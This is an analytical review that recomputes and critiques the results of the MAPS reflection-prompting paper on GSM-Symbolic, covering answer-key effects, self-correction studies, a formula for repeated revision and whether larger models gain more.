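De Souza Loureiro and colleagues define "symbolic loss" as a difference, but they report it as a percentage of the GSM8K score. For Llama 3.1-8B with CoT on P2, they report −54.26%, which is a drop of 44.6 points. With full MAPS, they report −28.80%, a drop of 27.5 points.

On the reported measure, full MAPS has the best result in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and altered version. GPT-4o-mini on P2 is one of the exceptions. Its loss was smallest with the plain prompt, when it scored 84.9% on GSM8K and 77.6% on P2, a gap of 7.3 points. Full MAPS widened the gap to 9.9 points, but it is still the better choice because it raised both scores, to 97.5% and 87.6%.

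The measured improvement in robustness also depends on the baseline. CoT raised the average GSM8K score by 8.9 points but the P2 score by only 3.9, which widened the gap from 16.1 points to 21.1. Full MAPS narrowed the gap by 12.4 points compared with CoT, but by only 7.4 compared with the plain prompt. About two-fifths of the apparent improvement over CoT therefore just reverses the widening that came with CoT.

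### A self-written prompt is about as good as a fixed one

De Souza Loureiro and colleagues compared the five conditions with a Friedman test. It ranks the conditions from best to worst within each of the 48 combinations of model and test set, then checks whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance. A follow-up Nemenyi test compares the conditions in pairs. Here, two conditions differ significantly if their average ranks are at least 0.88 apart.

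The average ranks, recomputed from the published accuracies, are 1.1 for full MAPS, 2.4 for one-round MAPS, 3.0 for fixed reflection, 4.1 for CoT and 4.4 for the plain prompt. Full MAPS is significantly better than the other four methods. One-round MAPS and fixed reflection do not differ significantly, and neither do CoT and the plain prompt.

Full MAPS was almost certain to beat one-round MAPS, since extra rounds with an answer key can't lower a score. The comparison between one-round MAPS and fixed reflection is more informative, because both methods get the same number of attempts. On average, the self-written prompts scored 0.3 points higher on GSM8K and 1.1 points higher on P2, which is a small gain for an extra call to the model.

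Llama 3.1-8B scored lower on P2 with its own prompts (54.0%) than with the fixed prompt (60.0%). The paper suggests that smaller models may struggle to write or use such prompts. But Gemma-2-9b, which is about the same size, scored higher with its own prompts (68.4% against 63.2%). Each score is based on 500 questions, so chance could explain much of either difference.

The paper's Friedman tests also contain errors, apparently because the software received tables with their rows and columns swapped. The paper reports the main statistic as 227.44, but with five conditions and 48 combinations it can't exceed 48 × 4 = 192. The correct value is about 146, which is still far beyond chance, and the ranking of the conditions holds. The paper uses a further test on P2 (p = 3.91 × 10⁻⁶) to argue that the models differ, but the p-value matches a comparison of the five conditions. The accompanying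 ranking orders the models by accuracy, not by how much they gained.

### AIME 2025 and MATH 500

The experiment also included two sets of harder problems, each run once. On AIME 2025, each problem is worth 3.3 points. Compared with CoT, full MAPS solved three more problems with DeepSeek-V3 (30.0% to 40.0%), one or two more with five other models, and no more with Llama 3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9b. These differences are too small to conclude much about any single model.

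MATH 500 is a selection of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and probability. Full MAPS had the highest score for every model, but CoT made a poor baseline here:

| Model | Plain (%) | CoT (%) | Fixed reflection (%) | Full MAPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 47 | 36 | 41 | 54 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 44 | 42 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66 | 63 | 64 | 70 |
| Mistral-Small-24b | 67 | 59 | 65 | 73 |
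| Gemma-2-27b | 48 | 42 | 44 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 58 | 56 | 60 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 63 | 66 | 76 |

CoT lowered accuracy for six of the eight models, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that it improved on the plain prompt across all models and datasets. It also lowered four of the AIME scores, by one problem each, and GPT-4o-mini's score on P2. Fixed reflection mostly recovered the accuracy lost with CoT, but five models still did better with the plain prompt. Full MAPS gained an average of 10.9 points over CoT but only 7.5 over the plain prompt. For Llama 3.1-8B, the gain was 18 points over CoT and 7 over the plain prompt.

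All the MATH 500 scores in the paper are whole percentages. With 500 problems, only about one score in five should be, so either these scores were rounded more than the others or fewer problems were used.

### The comparison with reasoning models

De Souza Loureiro and colleagues then compared their three best general-purpose models, each with full MAPS, against two reasoning models from OpenAI.

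| Test | GPT-4o + MAPS (%) | DeepSeek-V3 + MAPS (%) | Llama 3.1-70B + MAPS (%) | o1-preview (%) | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Main | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 92.7 | 96.6 |
| P1 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 97.2 |
| P2 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.4 |

The paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.218). The models with MAPS were not consistently more accurate, although the paper says they were. On the main version and on P1, o3-mini beat two of the three models with MAPS, and on P2, o1-preview beat Llama 3.1-70B with MAPS.

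As in the other Friedman tests, the reported p-value matches a ranking of the four test sets, when it should rank the five models. Ranking the models gives p = 0.29, so the conclusion of "no significant difference" stands. But this is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because a test on only four test sets had little chance of detecting a difference. Average ranks run from 1 to 5, and two models would need to be 3.05 apart to count as different.

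The conditions also weren't equal. The models with MAPS had up to four attempts at each problem and learned after each one whether it had failed. The reasoning models had no such help. On P2, GPT-4o needed little of it to catch up, since its CoT score of 91.5% was already within a point of o3-mini's. o1-preview's scores are identical to those Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, so they almost certainly come from that paper, which used different samples of questions. That doesn't fit the claim that all the models faced the same evaluation conditions.

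In the last experiment, three newer reasoning models used MAPS themselves. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, a gain of four problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini both rose from 80.0% to 86.7%, a gain of two problems each. On MATH 500, both Gemini models rose from 84% to 88%, and o4-mini rose from 76% to 82%. Reasoning models evidently also benefit from another attempt, but the experiment had no condition in which they simply tried again, so we can't tell whether the reflection helped.

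### What the extra rounds cost

The paper gives the cost of running 100 GSM-Symbolic questions at the providers' prices:

| Model | Main ($) | P1 ($) | P2 ($) | Accuracy on P2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o + MAPS | 0.944 | 0.918 | 1.067 | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B + MAPS | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.085 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini + MAPS | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.080 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B + MAPS | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 68.0 |
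| o3-mini | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.144 | 92.4 |

Llama 3.1-70B seems to be the best value, since it was about as accurate as o3-mini on P2 and cost 41% less. GPT-4o was the most accurate but cost more than seven times as much as o3-mini. GPT-4o's cost fell slightly from main to P1, although De Souza Loureiro and colleagues write that costs rose from main to P1 to P2 for every model. GPT-4o made fewer errors with CoT on P1 than on main, so fewer problems went on to a reflection round. The paper doesn't give the cost of CoT alone, so the cost of the reflection itself is unknown.

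These costs also depend on having an answer key, because the loop stops as soon as an answer matches it. With Llama 3.1-70B on P2, about 21% of problems needed a first round and 12% a second. At three calls per round, that averages at most 2.4 calls per problem. Without a key, running all three rounds on every problem would take ten calls per problem. If the cost rose in proportion, 100 questions would cost about $0.36, two and a half times as much as with o3-mini. Letting the model decide when to stop would be cheaper, but it would then have to identify which of its answers were right.

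## What the answer key contributes to the gains

Self-Refine, one of the best-known reflection methods, gained almost nothing on mathematics when the model had to judge its own answers. Madaan and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, with up to four rounds of feedback and revision, and it did well on most of them. For example, GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that required working up to 30 given concepts into a sentence. But on GSM8K, the mathematics task, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

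The critique was the weak point. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points. *Self-Contrast* (2024) reports a manual check of reflections that failed to correct wrong GSM8K answers. The feedback was overconfident in 53.5% of these cases and highly inconsistent in 45.3%.

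So the models could repair some of their mistakes once an answer key identified which answers were wrong. The key also kept them from revising answers that were already right. This probably matters more for strong models, which have far more right answers than wrong ones.

### The same loop with and without a key

Huang and colleagues compared the two conditions directly. The models answered GSM8K problems, reviewed their answers and answered again, for at most two rounds. Without the key, the model itself decided whether to keep its previous answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems and the other models on random samples of 200.

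| Model | First answer (%) | Up to two rounds with key (%) | One round without key (%) | Two rounds without key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | not tested | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | not tested | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 got four more problems right out of 200 with the answer key and 13 fewer without it. GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of three problems could easily be chance, unlike Llama-2's loss of 51. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than corrected a mistake.

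These are old models, and the result belongs to 2023. The paper's two complaints about how researchers test self-correction have aged better.

Reflection uses several calls to the model, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% on GSM8K after two rounds of debate, which takes nine answers per problem. Self-consistency, which samples independent answers and takes the most common one, reached 88.2% with nine answers and 82.5% with three. It needs no answer key either, so it is the natural baseline for any reflection method said to work without one.

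The other complaint is that a weak first prompt can inflate the gains. Self-Refine's large gain on the sentence-writing task came partly from a first prompt that didn't clearly ask for all the concepts, when the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%. The MAPS results on MATH 500 have a similar problem, since the baseline CoT prompt did worse than the plain question for most models.

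### A formula for repeated revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the whole process with two numbers. The *confidence level* (CL) is the probability that a right answer is still right after a round of revision. The *critique score* (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If $\text{Acc}_{t-1}$ is the accuracy before round $t$, the accuracy after it is

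$$\text{Acc}_t = CL \cdot \text{Acc}_{t-1} + CS \cdot (1 - \text{Acc}_{t-1}).$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong answers that the model repairs. Accuracy stops changing when losses and repairs balance. If that happens at accuracy $U$, then $U(1 - CL) = (1 - U)\,CS$, which gives

$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}.$$

Subtracting $U$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to $U$ by $CL - CS$. After $t$ rounds,

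$$\text{Acc}_t = U - (CL - CS)^t\,(U - \text{Acc}_0).$$

The starting accuracy $\text{Acc}_0$ therefore affects how much accuracy changes, but not where it ends up. Yang and colleagues call $U$ an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it. If a model starts above $U$, its accuracy falls with every round.

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers and repairs 25% of its wrong ones. Then $U = 0.25 / 0.30$, or about 83%. The table shows two sets of problems under these rates, one starting at 50% accuracy and the other at 95.5%.

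| Round | Harder set (%) | Easier set (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 95.5 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 91.9 | 31.9 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 89.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 71.9 | 87.5 | 15.6 |
| Limit | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0 |

Accuracy falls on the easier set because the model has few wrong answers to correct. It starts with 191 of the 200 problems right. In the first round, it changes about ten of those right answers to wrong ones and corrects about two of the nine wrong ones. To break even, it would have to keep nearly 99% of its right answers.

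These rates are close to those implied by GPT-4's scores in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. With the key, GPT-4 corrected four of its nine errors in two rounds, a CS of about 0.25 per round. Given that CS, its first-round score without the key implies a CL of about 0.95. From these two values, the formula predicts a second-round score without the key of 88.7%, and the observed score was 89.0%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives a CS of 0.19, a CL of 0.93 and a predicted second-round score of 74.5%, against 74.7% observed. Nine errors are far too few to estimate GPT-4's CS precisely, but both models' results fit a simple account in which the key raises CL to 1 and does not change CS.

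### A gap can close while the model gets worse

If a model has the same CL and CS on original and altered problems, each round multiplies the robustness gap by $CL - CS$, whatever the starting scores. In the example, the gap shrinks by 30% a round. After three rounds it is 29.9 points smaller, but 8.0 of those points come from a lower score on the easier set.

The gap can even shrink while both scores fall. For example, a model might solve 95.5% of the original problems and 85% of the altered ones, with the same CL and CS as before. Both scores start above the limit of 83%, so both fall. After three rounds they are 87.5% and 83.9%, and the gap has shrunk from 10.5 points to 3.6. A paper that reported only the gap could present this as a gain in robustness of almost two-thirds, even though the model now solves fewer problems of both kinds.

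The gap closes completely only because the two sets share the same rates. If the model misreads altered problems and repeats the misreadings on review, CS should be lower on them. With a CL of 0.95 on both sets and a CS of 0.25 on the originals but 0.10 on the altered problems, accuracy approaches limits of 83% and 67%, so a gap of about 17 points remains however many rounds the model gets. A direct test of whether reflection makes a model more robust would therefore measure CL and CS separately on each set.

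An answer key changes the picture, because it sets CL to 1. The formula becomes

$$\text{Acc}_t = 1 - (1 - CS)^t\,(1 - \text{Acc}_0),$$

and accuracy tends to 100% as long as CS stays above zero. Each round multiplies the share of errors by $1 - CS$, and if CS is the same on both sets, it multiplies the gap by $1 - CS$ too. With a key, then, a gap shrinks even if reflection does nothing special for altered problems. This is the ceiling effect again. Full MAPS removed about 60% of the errors on GSM8K and on each version of GSM-Symbolic, which corresponds to a CS of roughly 0.26 per round, and the average gap on P2 shrank by 59%.

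Yang and colleagues tested the formula in the intrinsic setting over five rounds, on selected combinations of eight models and eight benchmarks, including GSM8K. They estimated CL and CS from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the observed ones. For Llama-3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. When the researchers planted first answers to set the model's starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was always about the same.

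That test provides only limited evidence about MAPS because its prompt repeated the question rather than requesting a critique, and the model saw only its latest answer, whereas MAPS lists all the previous ones. The theory depends on the model seeing only its latest answer, since otherwise the chance of a repair could change with the number of failed attempts in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues observed limits that were not very high, but they go too far in writing that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". As they point out themselves, the limit depends on the prompt as well as the model. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from round to round, so a bad prompt can push the limit below the starting accuracy. A better prompt, or a model trained to revise, could presumably raise it.

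### MAPS falls short of the formula

The answer-key version of the formula is easy to check against the MAPS results on P2. The scores after the first answer and after one round give CS, and the formula then predicts the score after three rounds.

| | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, with CoT (%) | 37.6 | 91.5 |
| After one round (%) | 54.0 | 97.6 |
| CS in the first round | 0.26 | 0.72 |
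| Predicted after three rounds (%) | 75.0 | 99.8 |
| Observed after three rounds (%) | 68.0 | 98.4 |
| Average CS in rounds two and three | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Both models finish below the prediction, as do the other six, which miss it by 2 to 8 points. CS must have fallen after the first round for all eight models.

The likely reason is that the model corrects the easy errors first. A slip in arithmetic may disappear on almost any second attempt, while a misreading can survive many. The single-question version of Yang and colleagues' theory allows for this by giving each question $i$ its own constant repair probability $c_i$. With a key, a wrong answer then survives $t$ rounds with probability $(1 - c_i)^t$. The CS of the whole set is the average of $c_i$ over the questions that are still wrong. That average falls as questions with a high $c_i$ are corrected, even though the model and each question's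 $c_i$ stay the same.

A made-up example shows that this is enough to explain Llama's result. Suppose half of its initial errors each have a 48% chance of being repaired in each round, and the other half a 4% chance. The CS of the whole set starts at 0.26, then drops to 0.19 and 0.14. Accuracy after three rounds is 68.0%, exactly as observed, although many other mixtures would fit as well. The shortfall can therefore occur without any decline in the quality of the reflection.

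GPT-4o's figures are based on very few problems. About 12 of its 500 answers were still wrong after the first round, and eight after the third. Still, its CS fell from 0.72 to about the same level as Llama's, which suggests that there is a small set of problems that reflection rarely fixes. Some of them may be ambiguous rather than hard.

The promise of 100% accuracy also holds only if the model can solve every problem. If it can never solve some of them, CS drops to zero once only those are left, and extra rounds don't raise accuracy.

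CS stayed constant for Yang and colleagues but not here, at least partly because their experiment had no answer key. Without a key, the model sometimes changes a right answer to an easy problem into a wrong one, which puts an easily repaired error back among the wrong answers, whereas with a key, an easy problem leaves the loop for good once the model has solved it. Constant rates in an intrinsic experiment are therefore no reason to expect constant rates in one with a key.

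### The control that MAPS lacks

Even with the key accounted for, the CS of a MAPS round combines the effect of reflection with the effect of another attempt. An experiment could separate the two by giving the model the same number of fresh attempts at each problem without reflection, stopping at the first answer that matches the key.

The fresh attempts would need a temperature above zero, or the model would give much the same answer each time. MAPS avoids this at temperature 0 only because its prompt changes each round.

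The published scores can't replace the control. Full MAPS allows four attempts, and Llama 3.1-8B solved 37.6% of P2 on the first. If all the problems were equally hard for it and the attempts were independent, four attempts would solve $1 - 0.624^4$, or about 85%. If it always solved the same 37.6% and never the rest, four attempts would still solve 37.6%. The observed 68.0% lies between the two, so reflection could account for much of the gain or none of it, and could even have done harm.

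A new attempt can also succeed when the critique is wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags and $18. In its review, it wrongly rejected the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is stated in the problem. It then calculated 16 × ¾ = 12 bags and reached the right answer of $24.

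Renze and Guven, whose prompts MAPS adapts, included a condition close to the missing control. Their "Retry" agent learned only that its answer was wrong and tried again. With this agent, GPT-4 rose from 78.6% to 82.7% on their 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The agents that wrote fuller reflections did better, up to 93.2% for the one that combined every kind. But unlike Retry, they all drew on the correct answer, and their reflections still contained hints after it was removed, as Renze and Guven acknowledge.

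Retry's gain is less impressive than it looks, because knowing that one option is wrong makes guessing easier. GPT-4 corrected 41 of its 214 errors, or 19%. On a four-option question, guessing at random among the other three would succeed a third of the time. On the SAT math questions, however, Retry took GPT-4 from 90% to 99%, and none of the fuller reflections did better, even with the hints.

More recent experiments make the comparison properly, though on other tasks. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B a fixed budget in dollars and let them retry failed problems. The methods compared included Reflexion, in which a model writes down lessons from each failure and reads them before the next attempt. Plain CoT with retries generally solved more for the same money. It reached 94% on the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an expression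 equal to 24 from four given numbers. Raising the temperature to 1.0 let GPT-4o-mini solve every puzzle with half the budget. On programming problems, plain retries levelled off early, and Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake them if the budget is large enough.

A budget in dollars favours short prompts, and someone who cares only about accuracy might prefer to match the number of attempts. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *VRL-Bench*. The conditions in each comparison shared a first attempt, so they differed only in what happened after a failure. On 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, GPT-4o-mini solved 36% at the first attempt. After up to five attempts, it solved 50% with fresh retries and 49% with Reflexion.

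Their main experiment tested three newer models on two sets of web tasks, with up to six attempts per task. Reflexion beat fresh retries in four of the six combinations of model and task set. In a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4 nano solved 55% of the tasks with reflections and 39% without, a difference well beyond chance. GLM-4.7-FlashX solved 46% with reflections and 50% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So adding reflection to a retry sometimes helps a good deal.

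The two approaches also help with different problems. On a set of 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-4o-mini solved 15 with reflections that it missed with fresh retries, and 13 with fresh retries that it missed with reflections. It did best when it saw the reflections before only some of the attempts, solving 81.3% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mistaken reflection can keep the model on a bad approach that it would have dropped in a fresh attempt. MAPS may have the same weakness, because it shows the model its failed answers and a new reflection in every round.

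None of these experiments used GSM-Symbolic, and the task most like a word problem was HotPotQA. On this evidence, a substantial part of the MAPS gains probably comes from the extra attempts. The control would take little compute, since the ten calls of a full MAPS run would be enough for ten fresh attempts instead of four.

### Self-correction without a key since 2023

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied to Huang and colleagues in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blaming the losses on leading prompts and a temperature above zero. In the original experiments with GPT-3.5, the review prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that the answer has problems. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 was asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it noted that snakes also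 live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when given a neutral request to verify the answer.

This explains much of the damage, but the remaining benefit is tiny. On CommonSenseQA, the benchmark of everyday knowledge that contains this question, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round in the original experiment. With neutral prompts at temperature 0, it rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or to 76.49% when the model gave its reasons before its verdict. These are gains of one and seven questions out of 1,221. In the formula, a neutral prompt brings CL close to 1 but has little effect on CS.

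Neutral wording didn't raise accuracy on GSM8K either. Huang and colleagues also tested three review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo at temperature 0, including one that described the answer as possibly correct or incorrect. With the best of the three, accuracy was 91.0% after review, half a point lower than before.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, applies a range of correction methods to newer models, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. These are the average scores on the three mathematical datasets for the methods that use no outside tools. CoVe (chain of verification) has the model write and answer questions that check its own answer. RCI is the critique-and-improve method whose prompts Huang and colleagues had used.

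| Method | GSM8K (%) | AQUA (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 86.5 | 61.2 | 75.1 |
| CoT | 92.0 | 60.2 | 72.6 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| CoVe | 92.2 | 71.1 | 79.3 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 48.3 | 65.0 |

On GSM8K, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points over the plain prompt, but CoT alone gained 5.5. On the harder AQUA and MATH, Self-Refine and CoVe beat both baselines by 4 to 11 points. The formula predicts some of this, since a model that makes more errors is more likely to start below its limit. The choice of method also matters a lot, since Reflexion lost between 10 and 19 points. Reasoning models gained little overall.

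The table doesn't include self-consistency with the same number of calls, so the gains on harder problems may be no larger than those from a simple vote. Elsewhere in the results, the plain prompt scored 18.6% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions with four options each, where guessing should give about 25%. Self-Refine scored 40.7%. A score below chance often means that the marking program couldn't read some of the answers, in which case part of the gain would come from tidier formatting.

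The largest recent gains come from Self-Thought, a method that drops the critique. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the model turn the problem into a general template that lists the problem's variables, constraints and type, then solve it again using the template as a guide. The table shows the results of one round without an answer key. The means cover five tasks: the Game of 24, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 60 problems in total.

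| Model | Mean, first answer (%) | Mean, Self-Refine (%) | Mean, Self-Thought (%) | AIME solved at first | AIME, Self-Refine | AIME, Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 54 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 | 43 | 44 | 46 |

Wan and colleagues also report how many answers changed in each direction, which gives CL and CS directly. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini kept only 37% of its right answers with Self-Refine and corrected 18% of its wrong ones. With Self-Thought, it kept 95% and corrected 83%. Intrinsic revision can evidently work well on some tasks, and Yang and colleagues dismissed it too quickly.

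It is less clear that this is self-correction. The template describes the task rather than the mistake, so it might help just as much if the model wrote it before its first answer. Huang and colleagues raised this objection about first prompts. The distinction matters little for altered word problems. A template that makes the model list the quantities and constraints again seems better suited to catching a misreading than a general request to look for errors. But Wan and colleagues didn't test altered problems, and the AIME gains for the two reasoning models are three or four problems out of 60.

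A different idea is to replace the answer key with the model's own confidence, so that it revises only the answers it doubts. Let $h$ be the share of wrong answers that this rule selects for revision, and $f$ the share of right answers that it selects by mistake. If CL and CS are the same for the selected answers as for the rest, one round changes accuracy by

$$h \cdot CS \cdot (1 - \text{Acc}) - f \cdot (1 - CL) \cdot \text{Acc}.$$

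Using an answer key corresponds to $h = 1$ and $f = 0$, while revising every answer corresponds to $h = f = 1$. With the rates from the earlier example and a starting accuracy of 95.5%, revision raises accuracy only if the rule selects wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones. At a starting accuracy of 50%, even revising every answer raises accuracy.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use an equation of this kind to look for cases where confidence would be good enough. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B on a range of tasks and found only one marginal case, where the gain on fresh questions was negligible. The smallest models changed many answers, but their confidence was a poor guide to which ones were wrong. Confidence was a better guide in the larger models, which hardly changed any answers.

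Chen and colleagues' more important finding is that unreadable answers can distort the measured effect of revision. A model may run out of space before it states its final answer, and the marking program then counts the answer as wrong. If the revision gives the same result in readable form, it looks like a correction. Similarly, a right answer that becomes unreadable after revision looks like damage. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from those in which both answers were readable. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, formatting generally had a larger effect than real changes of answer. Switching to prompts that left the model enough room turned an apparent loss into an apparent gain, while the real changes stayed small.

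They also forced a readable answer out of reasoning the models had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and the effect among readable answers. In a smaller test with two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, revision seemed to add up to 27.5 points, but the net effect among readable answers was exactly zero for all five model-task combinations.

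Some of the older results may contain the same error, although Huang and colleagues did add format instructions to their prompts. MAPS is also exposed to it, because a program that compares answers with the key marks an unreadable answer wrong and sends it back for another attempt. A model could therefore gain accuracy just by stating its answer more clearly the second time. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues don't report how many of the first answers were unreadable. A count would be easy to add to any rerun and would matter most for the smaller models, which had the most answers marked wrong.

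## Do larger models gain more? The MAPS figures recomputed

Llama 3.1-8B gained 30.4 points on P2 with full MAPS, more than any other model in the experiment. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues nevertheless list it with the smaller models that "did not exhibit meaningful improvements", and conclude that "larger models derive the greatest benefit from prompting techniques". They based this conclusion on a ranking of the models by accuracy, which does not measure how much each model improved. Whether larger models improved more depends on the measure used. Small models gained more points, larger ones generally removed a larger share of their errors, and the odds ratio shows no clear trend with size.

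### A ranking of accuracy

The ranking uses the same Friedman and Nemenyi tests as the comparison of prompts. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* presents these tests for comparing several methods across several datasets. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues treat the eight models as the methods and the five prompting conditions as the datasets. Under each condition, the most accurate model on P2 gets rank 1 and the least accurate gets rank 8.

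The average ranks, recomputed from the published scores, are 1.2 for GPT-4o, 2.0 for DeepSeek-V3, 3.9 for Llama 3.1-70B, 4.0 for Mistral-Small-24b, 4.6 for Gemma-2-27b, 5.3 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.0 for Gemma-2-9b and 8.0 for Llama 3.1-8B. This is the same order as in the paper. Llama 3.1-8B came last under every condition, and would still have come last if full MAPS had raised its score by 41 points instead of 30. Two of the five conditions, the plain prompt and CoT, involve no reflection.

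The published p-value comes from comparing the prompts, but ranking the models also gives a p-value well below 0.001. So the models differ in accuracy, as expected.

Ranks also leave out the size of a difference. In *MARS*, Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) call this "magnitude-blindness" because a win by 0.01% counts as much as a win by 50%. With eight models and five conditions, two average ranks must be at least 4.70 apart to differ significantly. The two Llama models' average ranks are only 4.1 apart, so the difference isn't significant even on accuracy, although the 70B model scored 25 to 42 points higher under every condition.

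The result of comparing two models can also depend on which other models are ranked, as *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) warns. If the two Llama models were the only ones ranked, the same scores would put them 1.0 rank apart. The required difference would be 0.88, so the gap between them would become significant.

### Four measures of the gain

A fair comparison of gains has to start from each model's own CoT score. There are at least four reasonable ways to do this:

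- Points gained is the score with full MAPS minus the score with CoT.
- The share of errors removed divides the points gained by the CoT error rate. Full MAPS revises only wrong answers, so this is also the chance that a problem the model first got wrong comes right within three rounds.
- The share of the gap closed compares the gap between GSM8K and P2 before and after. It depends on four scores instead of two.
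- The odds ratio divides the odds of a right answer with full MAPS by the odds with CoT.

With CoT, the gap to GSM8K was 82.2 − 37.6 = 44.6 points for the 8B Llama model and 94.8 − 79.2 = 15.6 points for the 70B model. Full MAPS reduced these gaps to 95.5 − 68.0 = 27.5 and 98.4 − 92.8 = 5.6 points.

| Measure | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 68.0 − 37.6 = 30.4 | 92.8 − 79.2 = 13.6 |
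| Errors removed | 30.4 / 62.4 = 49% | 13.6 / 20.8 = 65% |
| Gap closed | (44.6 − 27.5) / 44.6 = 38% | (15.6 − 5.6) / 15.6 = 64% |
| Odds ratio | (68.0 / 32.0) / (37.6 / 62.4) = 3.5 | (92.8 / 7.2) / (79.2 / 20.8) = 3.4 |

The 8B model gained more than twice as many points as the 70B model, but the 70B model removed a larger share of its errors and closed more of its gap. Their odds ratios are almost equal. Gemma-2 is the only other family in the experiment with two models of known size. Its 9B model gained 27.6 points and its 27B model gained 15.2, but the 27B model removed a larger share of its errors (70% against 57%), closed more of its gap (70% against 55%) and had a slightly higher odds ratio (4.0 against 3.6).

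Here are all eight models, with the two of undisclosed size at the bottom:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Points gained | Errors removed (%) | Gap closed (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 | 30.4 | 49 | 38 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 9 | 27.6 | 57 | 55 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24b | 24 | 18.0 | 78 | 84 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 27 | 15.2 | 70 | 70 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 70 | 13.6 | 65 | 64 | 3.4 |
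| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 9.2 | 62 | 70 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 16.8 | 58 | 59 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 6.9 | 81 | 118 | 5.7 |

Among the six models of known size, the points gained fall steadily as size increases. The share of errors removed is lowest for the two smallest models, peaks with Mistral-Small-24b, and then falls, so the largest models do not gain most on either measure. DeepSeek-V3's place in the size order is debatable, because it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

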